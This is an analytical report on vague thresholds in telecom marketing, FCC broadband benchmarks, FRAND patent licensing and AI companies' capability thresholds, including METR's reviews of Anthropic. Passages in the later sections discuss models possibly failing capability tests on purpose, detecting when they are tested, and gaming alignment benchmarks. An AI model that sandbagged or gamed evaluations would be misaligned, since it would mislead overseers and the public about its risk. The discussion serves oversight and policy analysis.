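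AT&T objected that Opensignal hadn't checked whether each phone was in a 5G Evolution area at the time. Opensignal had left this out deliberately, because the other carriers' best 4G technology was also available only in some places. But data from Ookla, which runs a popular speed test, put AT&T first in early 2019, with weekly averages between 34.3 and 40.7 Mbps, according to PhoneArena. Those averages covered AT&T's whole network, however, and even 40.7 Mbps was only a good 4G speed. Real 5G could be 10 to 40 times faster than 4G, according to *Sprint Goes to Court to Block AT&T’s Controversial ‘5GE’ Label as Misleading* (Pressman, 2019).

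Sprint sued AT&T in February 2019. It had commissioned a survey in which 54% of consumers thought 5G E was a 5G service or something better. AT&T asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Sprint had not accused it of misrepresenting its compliance with an industry standard, and that consumers don't understand 5G standards, as Wireless Estimator reports. But that second argument also helps Sprint, because consumers who don't understand the standards have only the label to go on.

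The companies settled in April on undisclosed terms, so no court decided the question. AT&T reportedly kept the right to use "5G E" (AppleInsider, *Sprint, AT&T reach settlement in lawsuit over rebranding 4G as '5G E'*).

T-Mobile took its complaint to the National Advertising Division, the investigative arm of the advertising industry's self-regulatory system, and won both there and on appeal. BBB National Programs' *After Appeal, NARB Recommends AT&T Discontinue '5G Evolution'* (2020) gives the appeal panel's reasoning. Nobody disputed that the network was not 5G, so the panel only had to decide what a reasonable customer would think. It found that the word "Evolution" did not make this clear to customers, since the E in LTE also stands for "evolution" and they might well conclude that the network had already evolved into 5G.

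AT&T disagreed with the ruling but said it would comply. It then said the ruling did not cover the icon on people's phones, because the icon was not advertising (MediaPost's *AT&T's 5G Evolution, Slammed by Ad Board, Lives On As Smartphone Icon*). The ruling came about 17 months after the icon appeared. By then, AT&T expected to have nationwide 5G within months. Arbel (2020), in *AT&T to drop misleading ‘5G’ marketing for non-5G networks*, found it unclear what AT&T would change.

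The advertising bodies' authority depends on companies cooperating. In 2025 the National Advertising Division told AT&T to withdraw an advertisement about T-Mobile's record of misleading claims, and AT&T sued, arguing that it had never signed anything binding it to the division's rules. T-Mobile then refused to take part in a review of its own 5G claims, citing AT&T's lawsuit, and the division referred it to the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general (BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Will Refer T-Mobile to the Federal Trade Commission* (2025)). AT&T dropped the suit in December after the division retracted its demand. Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Drops Ad Watchdog Suit* (2025) notes that the division's decisions have no legal force, although broadcasters and websites sometimes pull advertisements because of them.

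An AI company's rival could bring a similar complaint about "AGI", but it would probably be harder to win. The panel could rule against AT&T because everyone accepted that the network failed the 5G standard. OpenAI has not conceded that Astra falls short of AGI, and a panel would first have to choose a definition of the term. A complaint about a benchmark score would be much closer to the 5G E case, because others could rerun the test.

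### How fast broadband has to be

In section 706 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the FCC to report every year on whether "advanced telecommunications capability" is reaching all Americans "in a reasonable and timely fashion". If it isn't, the FCC must take "immediate action" to remove barriers to investment and promote competition. Congress described the capability only loosely, as a high-speed connection that can carry high-quality voice, data, graphics and video, and the FCC sets the minimum speed that qualifies.

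In January 2015 the FCC raised the minimum speeds for broadband from 4 Mbps for downloads and 1 Mbps for uploads to 25 and 3, usually written 25/3. By the new measure, 55 million Americans could not get broadband. A home with a 10 Mbps connection no longer counted as served. The cable industry's trade body objected that supporters of the higher figure exaggerated the speed a typical household needed. Internet providers also had reason to worry about what the FCC would do with a negative finding. A year earlier, in *Verizon v. FCC*, a federal appeals court had accepted that section 706 gave the agency power to regulate how providers treat internet traffic, though it struck down most of the rules in that case.

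The FCC raised the threshold to 100/20 Mbps in March 2024 and concluded that deployment was too slow, which triggered its duty to act (Inside Global Tech's *FCC Raises Speed Benchmark for Fixed Broadband Services* (2024)). According to the Benton Institute's *How the FCC Got to 100/20* (2024), it had little choice about the number because Congress had classed places without 100/20 service as "underserved" in 2021. The FCC also considered the speeds providers advertised (Converge Digest's *FCC Increases Broadband Speed Benchmark to 100/20 Mbps*), so the companies had helped to raise the threshold by selling 100 Mbps as normal.

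The table shows five of the FCC's findings.

| Year of report | Threshold (Mbps) | Americans without access | FCC majority | Reasonable and timely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25/3 | 55 million | Democratic | No |
| 2018 | 25/3 | 24 million | Republican | Yes |
| 2021 | 25/3 | Under 14.5 million | Republican | Yes |
| 2024 | 100/20 | 24 million | Democratic | No |
| 2026 | 100/20 | 10.6 million | Republican | Yes |

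Between the 2021 and 2024 reports, the number of people without broadband rose by almost 10 million even though companies kept building networks. Much of the increase came from the higher threshold. Some of it may have come from better maps, because the FCC used to count a whole census block as served if a provider could serve one home in it.

In the 2018 and 2024 reports, the FCC majorities reached opposite conclusions, even though about the same number of people lacked access to broadband as the FCC then defined it. Setting a precise speed had not settled the matter because "reasonable and timely" remained vague.

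Sukow's *Commission Splits Over “Reasonable and Timely” Portion of Section 706 Report* reports that the 2024 finding passed by three votes to two on party lines. Brendan Carr, one of the dissenters, had argued that a negative finding could be used to justify more aggressive regulation. After he became chairman in 2025, the FCC proposed to ask whether broadband "is being deployed", meaning whether providers were making progress, instead of whether they had already deployed it. Both are possible readings of the statute. The August 2026 figures looked very good on the first reading, since the number of people without 100/20 service had fallen by about 43% in two years, but on the second, deployment was incomplete because 10.6 million people still lacked that service.

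The FCC (2026) found that deployment was reasonable and timely. It kept the 100/20 threshold but dropped a long-term goal of 1,000/500 and stopped considering affordability. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Pleased With Pace of Broadband Deployments* (2026) reports that Carr had always thought affordability was outside the agency's job. Anna Gomez, the lone Democrat, objected to both changes. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026), she also called it misleading to count 99.7% of the population as having access to 100/20 service by satellite, because fewer than half of satellite users got those speeds in 2025. The FCC reported coverage both with and without satellite, and the 10.6 million figure excludes satellite.

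In *Broadband Speed*, GAO, Congress's audit office, had already recommended that the FCC report more consistently from year to year so that its conclusions wouldn't look arbitrary.

Section 706 resembles a capability threshold in a safety framework in that the body that decides whether the trigger has been met must also act on it. A commission that dislikes regulation has a reason to find that broadband deployment is adequate, just as an AI company that doesn't want to pause has a reason to find that its model is below the threshold.

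But a critic of the FCC can look up the coverage figures, read the dissents and redo the calculations. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that for Astra before its release. The incentives to produce evidence are also opposite. An internet provider that wants less regulation can get it by building faster networks and reporting them. An AI company's duties increase as its model gets better, so a company that wants fewer duties is better off testing the model less thoroughly.

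### "Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory"

A mobile phone uses technology covered by thousands of patents. Many are essential, meaning that nobody can follow a standard such as 4G or 5G without using them. Once a standards body chooses a patented technology over its competitors, phone makers have no alternative, and the owner could charge far more than the invention was worth on its own. Standards bodies therefore ask owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. ETSI, the European body behind several mobile standards, asks for an irrevocable written promise, but it doesn't define the terms and leaves companies to negotiate them.

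The vagueness of "reasonable" is deliberate. Suppose a patent owner thinks a reasonable royalty is 1% of the price of a $400 phone, or $4, while the manufacturer thinks it is 1% of the price of the $20 chip that uses the invention, or 20 cents. If companies had to settle disputes like this over thousands of patents before engineers could adopt the technology, the standard might never be finished. The word "reasonable" lets both companies sign and get on with the engineering. It also keeps competitors from fixing prices together, which tends to draw the attention of competition authorities. Many members both own patents and make products, so they don't know in advance which side of a dispute they will be on.

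The IEEE had complained in 2010 that the ITU's "4G" was too narrow. In 2015 it tried to define a "reasonable rate" for patents in its own standards, including Wi-Fi. The rate had to exclude any value a patent gained from being in the standard. The IEEE also recommended considering the smallest product that used the invention, which in the example above would favour 20 cents over $4. It also restricted patent owners' ability to get court orders banning products. Several large owners, including Qualcomm, Nokia and Ericsson, refused to promise to license their patents on these terms. In 2022 the IEEE revised the policy, effective January 2023. It kept the basic definition but made the recommended considerations optional and relaxed the limits on court orders.

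The 2015 definition would have cost the patent owners money, so precision alone doesn't explain why they left. They might have been happy with an equally precise definition based on the price of the whole phone, but then the manufacturers would have objected. The vague wording kept everyone involved because any precise version was likely to hurt someone who could leave. In 2023 the European Commission proposed having an EU office assess FRAND terms, and in 2025 it moved to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

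So judges have had to decide case by case what "reasonable" means. In *Microsoft v. Motorola*, Motorola wanted 2.25% of the price of products such as the Xbox, which Microsoft said would cost it more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 an American judge set royalties worth about $1.8 million a year.

*Unwired Planet v. Huawei* went further. Unwired Planet had bought patents from Ericsson and in 2014 asked for 0.2% of the price of Huawei's 4G phones. In 2017 Mr Justice Birss, in the English High Court, worked out a rate from comparable licences. He put the price of Ericsson's own 4G patents at 0.8% and judged Unwired Planet's to be worth about 7.7% as much:

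0.8% × 7.69% ≈ 0.062%

After adjusting for where Unwired Planet held patents, the judge set a royalty of 0.052% for 4G phones in major markets. On a $300 phone that is about 16 cents, compared with the 60 cents Unwired Planet had asked for. Huawei had to accept a worldwide licence on the court's terms or stop selling the infringing products in Britain. The UK Supreme Court upheld this in 2020. It also held that the "non-discriminatory" requirement did not entitle Huawei to the better terms Unwired Planet had given Samsung.

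Even after several such cases, the meaning of "fair" is still imprecise. In *Optis v. Apple*, the High Court decided in 2023 that Apple owed about $56 million for a licence to a portfolio that included Unwired Planet's patents. In 2025 the Court of Appeal applied the same law to the same evidence and raised this to $502 million, about nine times as much.

AI companies have also used loose wording to keep rivals together. The seven that made the White House commitments in 2023 might not have agreed on a list of tests for deciding which models to report on, since each test would have suited some of them better than others. Eisenberg's "unified diversity" describes both cases well.

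Fair licensing promises are easier to enforce than AI safety promises. A phone maker that thinks a royalty is unfair can go to court, and has millions of dollars at stake. No company had a similar stake in whether its competitors published their safety reports. A judge in a patent case can also look at what other companies have paid for similar patents, and a later court can correct a mistake by ordering one side to pay the difference. Adequate safeguards have no market price, and money would do little to repair the harm from a biological attack.

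OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft was a closer match to the telecom licensing disputes, since either company could have sued over AGI. But a judge would have had no comparable declarations to start from, whereas Mr Justice Birss had Ericsson's licences.

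## When looseness helps, and how to keep it accountable

The word "reasonable" works in patent licensing because companies can sign first and a judge can decide later what it means. Lawyers call such wording a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit, sets the test in advance, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves it to later judgment. Most capability thresholds are standards, and there are respectable reasons to write them that way.

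### When a standard is cheaper than a rule

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow set out the economics in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. Lawmakers work out what a rule requires once, before anyone acts, whereas judges work out what a standard requires afterwards, case by case, so people who want to obey a standard have to predict what a judge will decide. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, and the choice depends heavily on how often the question comes up. A rule is worth writing for a solvent that thousands of garages throw away every week, but probably not for a chemical that two laboratories use once a year.

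In its simplest form, a rule is cheaper if

number of decisions × saving per decision > extra cost of writing the rule

Suppose a validated test for a dangerous biological capability, with a pass mark, costs $3 million more to develop than a loosely worded threshold, but each decision under the loose threshold costs an extra $200,000 in experts' time. The test pays for itself after 15 decisions. A company that makes five such decisions a year, and whose models outgrow the test in two years, will make only ten. The loose threshold is cheaper for that company because fast progress makes the test obsolete before it recovers its cost.

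This is a good argument for loose thresholds, but it depends on one company paying for the test alone. If three companies shared the test, they would make 30 decisions in two years, and the rule would be cheaper.

Kaplow also had in mind a court or agency that would give the standard its content. Under a safety framework, the company decides that content itself, like a driver who decides after a crash what speed was reasonable. Judges give reasons that guide later cases, so a standard that is applied often gradually becomes more like a rule. A company's threshold decisions could have the same effect if it published its reasons and had to explain any departure from them. The economic case for standards supports deciding later, but not deciding alone or in private.

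### Published tests as targets

A company may also keep a threshold loose because an exact test stops working once people know what is in it. Models learn from internet text, which can include the answers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks (64) in HCAST, a test set METR uses to measure models' abilities, have public solutions. Those solutions are almost certainly in the training data of leading models.

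The effect of a leak depends on what the test is for. A model that has memorised answers to a hacking test looks more dangerous than it is, and the company may add unnecessary safeguards, whereas a model looks safer than it is if training has taught it how to behave on a test of honesty. Cotra (2026) worries about the second case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

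A model might also fail a test of dangerous abilities on purpose. To do this selectively, it has to recognise the test, and a published description may help it do so. In a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that models' awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

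These are reasons to hide the questions, but a company could still publish the pass mark, the number and type of tasks, the tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets. It could also publish half the questions. If a model scored 90% on 100 public questions and 70% on 100 equally hard secret ones, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and outsiders would know the public half had leaked.

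The company could publish a cryptographic hash of the secret half beforehand to prove that it had not changed the questions. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing one word of the file produces a different string. An evaluator who later received the questions could recompute the hash and check that it matched the published one. The published hash would not reveal the questions to the public.

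Deliberate failure on tests is harder to deal with, because details of how testers catch it may end up in the next model's training data. It is reasonable for a company to keep those methods confidential, but it could still tell the public whether it looked for deliberate failure and whether an outsider checked the method.

### Wrong lines and missing signatures

A threshold set too early may be in the wrong place, as Anthropic concluded about its self-copying threshold. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the company's separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin, who had objected that the rewrite abandoned commitments to slow down or stop.

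Amodei is right that a company needs to be able to correct a mistake, but a threshold with an expiry date would allow that. A company could publish a threshold for 12 months and promise to replace it by then, with the old one staying in force if it misses the deadline. Anthropic could still have dropped its self-copying threshold under this arrangement, but it would have been harder to do so without replacing it.

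The last argument for loose wording is that companies would sign nothing if the terms were exact. Several large patent owners refused to license on the IEEE's more precise terms, which supports this argument. It is relevant to joint promises such as the 2023 White House commitments. But a company can make its own framework more precise without anyone else's signature, though it may fear that competitors won't follow.

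Even for joint promises, companies can agree on a procedure without agreeing on a number. Each could state its own pass mark in advance and report the result in the same format. The European Code of Practice does something like this. The weakness is that a company can promise a measurable standard and then write "many" instead of a number, as OpenAI does in its tiers. Somebody therefore needs the power to send back a document that is too vague.

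### Tests and pass marks registered before training

The simplest way to limit a company's discretion is to make it commit to a test and a way of judging it before it knows the result. Drug researchers do this when they register their trials, and an AI company could register its main test, pass mark and method of analysis before training a model. It could still run other tests, or discount the main one if it found a fault, but readers would see that it had changed the plan.

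OpenAI sets scores in advance, which comes close to registration, but it doesn't commit to what it will conclude from them. Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance, partly because those tests might miss new risks. Under registration, companies could still add tests for new risks, but it would be harder to drop an old test after a bad score.

A company could still register 20 tests and talk about only the best one. Naming one main test in advance or reporting all 20 prevents that.

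### Safety margins below the line

With a safety margin, a company acts before a model reaches the dangerous level. The margin has to cover the error in the test and the progress a model may make before the next test. In the earlier example with a threshold of 70 and a standard error of 10 points, a company that wanted to be 95% confident had to act at about 54. If models also gain three points a month and the company tests every six months, it needs another 18 points of margin and should act at about 36.

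Anthropic dropped its sixfold margin in 2024 while doubling the interval between tests, although by this arithmetic a longer interval requires a wider margin. Its doubts about the number may be justified, but the case for some margin gets stronger as the science gets weaker, and a company that distrusts its number can choose a more cautious one. The drawback is that the company will add safeguards to many harmless models, which in this example means any model scoring between 36 and 70.

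### Dated definitions with a record of changes

Anthropic's policy has a changelog, and its August 2026 risk report has a section on what changed since the previous report. The changes include new thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons, and revisions to how the company redacts and reviews the reports. Records like these let critics show that Anthropic relaxed several requirements shortly before they would have applied.

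The record didn't prevent any of those changes. A stronger version would require the company to apply both the old and new definitions to its next model. If the model met only the old one, the company would have to defend the change to readers who could see its effect on a real model. This would take little extra work, since the company would already have most of the evidence.

### A default for unclear evidence

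Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as over a threshold because they could not rule out that the models had crossed it. This default protects the public only if the company applies it consistently. It is more useful with a stated confidence level, such as "unless we are 95% confident that the model is below the line", because otherwise the company can choose when the evidence is unclear enough for the default to apply.

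A default can also favour release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed federal framework that would make developers submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that the check would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to test their models. Suppose developers submitted 25 models a year and CAISI could finish testing ten in time. The other fifteen would be released without a finding, and a government that wanted fewer findings could hire fewer testers. If untested models had to wait instead, developers would have a reason to want CAISI well staffed.

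### METR's reviews of Anthropic

With all of these devices, the company still makes the final judgment. An outside body can make that judgment instead, as the expert panel in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft was meant to do, or it can review the company's judgment. Anthropic has tried outside review more than once, mostly with METR.

Anthropic and METR first attempted this in 2025, when Anthropic sent METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report arguing that the risk of sabotage by two of its models was very low. Both the report and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) changed as a result. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. Anthropic then prepared changes. METR's updated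 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered those changes and still found the support inadequate.

The next round covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

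This agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears. If the models are safe because they are weak, the conclusion stops holding as they get stronger, and the report's methods may not reveal when that happens.

The review also relied partly on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which the public could not see. Examples missing from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and its comments led only to small changes. Still, the review was fairly light, with no access beyond the internal report. It appeared 97 days after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime.

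METR got much more access for its next piece of work, which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

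"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but if that estimate had a standard error of 0.3, the chance that the real figure was above two would be about 46%, or somewhat less if the estimate was too high. Although the number in the threshold was clear, Anthropic's wording still decided which side of it the public thought the company was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under the default Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a plausible crossing would have counted as an actual one.

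Both of METR's findings can be right, because an early warning threshold is supposed to be set well below the point of danger. But the threshold is only useful if the company gives the warning.

### Who lets the reviewers in

More access did not lead to more public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, since a company worried about a race should probably not publish information that would accelerate it. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it means.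 METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together earlier in the year, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers "No", because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

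METR has called its host's report far from adequate, which counts against the stronger charge that it is a captive reviewer. But the charge that it lacks authority is correct. A reviewer that needs an invitation to review the next report has a reason to be careful with this one, and readers can't see the criticisms it chose not to make. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors can demand documents by law, and the bank cannot make them leave.

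Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review. It also calls for governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and ensure that evaluators have funding and access. That would help with staffing, and perhaps with conflicts of interest, but a developer that engages its own evaluator can still look for a lenient one.

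Cotra has a different worry, which better access would not remove. AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so a reviewer who disagrees with a company is offering one expert judgment against another. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that the field can develop standards from it. The redactions at Anthropic show how much companies may resist this, even when they invite reviewers in.

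### Amodei's waiting period

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. In it, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation built on five principles. Developers would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory, which would answer Gyges's point that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. A speed limit would restrict the use of AI to improve AI. The last principle is to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

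The speed limit is a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal. The proposal's sentence on the waiting period gives a number of days but no test for "significantly greater" and no baseline for the comparison.

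If developers applied the phrase themselves, they could avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps. Suppose "significantly" meant ten points on some index. A developer could train five models, each six points better than the last, and gain 30 points without ever waiting. A legislator could prevent this by measuring from the last model that had completed a wait. The second model would then be 12 points ahead and have to wait. An agency would have to choose the index, keep some of its questions secret and replace it when models reached the top of its scale. It would also have to decide when training ends, since a developer may keep improving a model for months after the first version works.

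Anthropic's own experiment has a different trigger. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) quotes the company's promise that, for 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on improving future ones. This avoids "significantly", because any advance counts. But it brings back the problem with the White House commitments. If the frontier means the best model in the industry, Anthropic could train its strongest model yet, find it slightly behind OpenAI's, and start using it the same day. If it means Anthropic's own best model, the promise covers far more models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

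Häggström finds 14 days inadequate almost beyond words. Forecasters also expect the effect to be modest. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that the 60-to-90-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, generously assuming that it applied to every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if "significantly" exempted small improvements. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures come from the same group's model of AI progress, so they do not confirm one another.

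Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or release if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". "Unacceptable" would be a standard of the kind Kaplow described, applied by an agency outside the company. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science is so poor. Lifland would put more weight on a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Regulators could measure that without ranking models, although they would have to decide which work counts as research.

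Other terms in such laws need the same attention. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that legislation cover models with "strong enough capabilities" to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to catch very large developers. The thresholds are easy to apply, but an agency would have to define "strong enough". The Institute for Security and Technology argues that whether anything in a law is enforceable depends on defining terms like this precisely.

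According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the legislation. A developer that split its progress into six-point steps could then satisfy the waiting rule and still have to defend the practice in court, though only after someone had been hurt.
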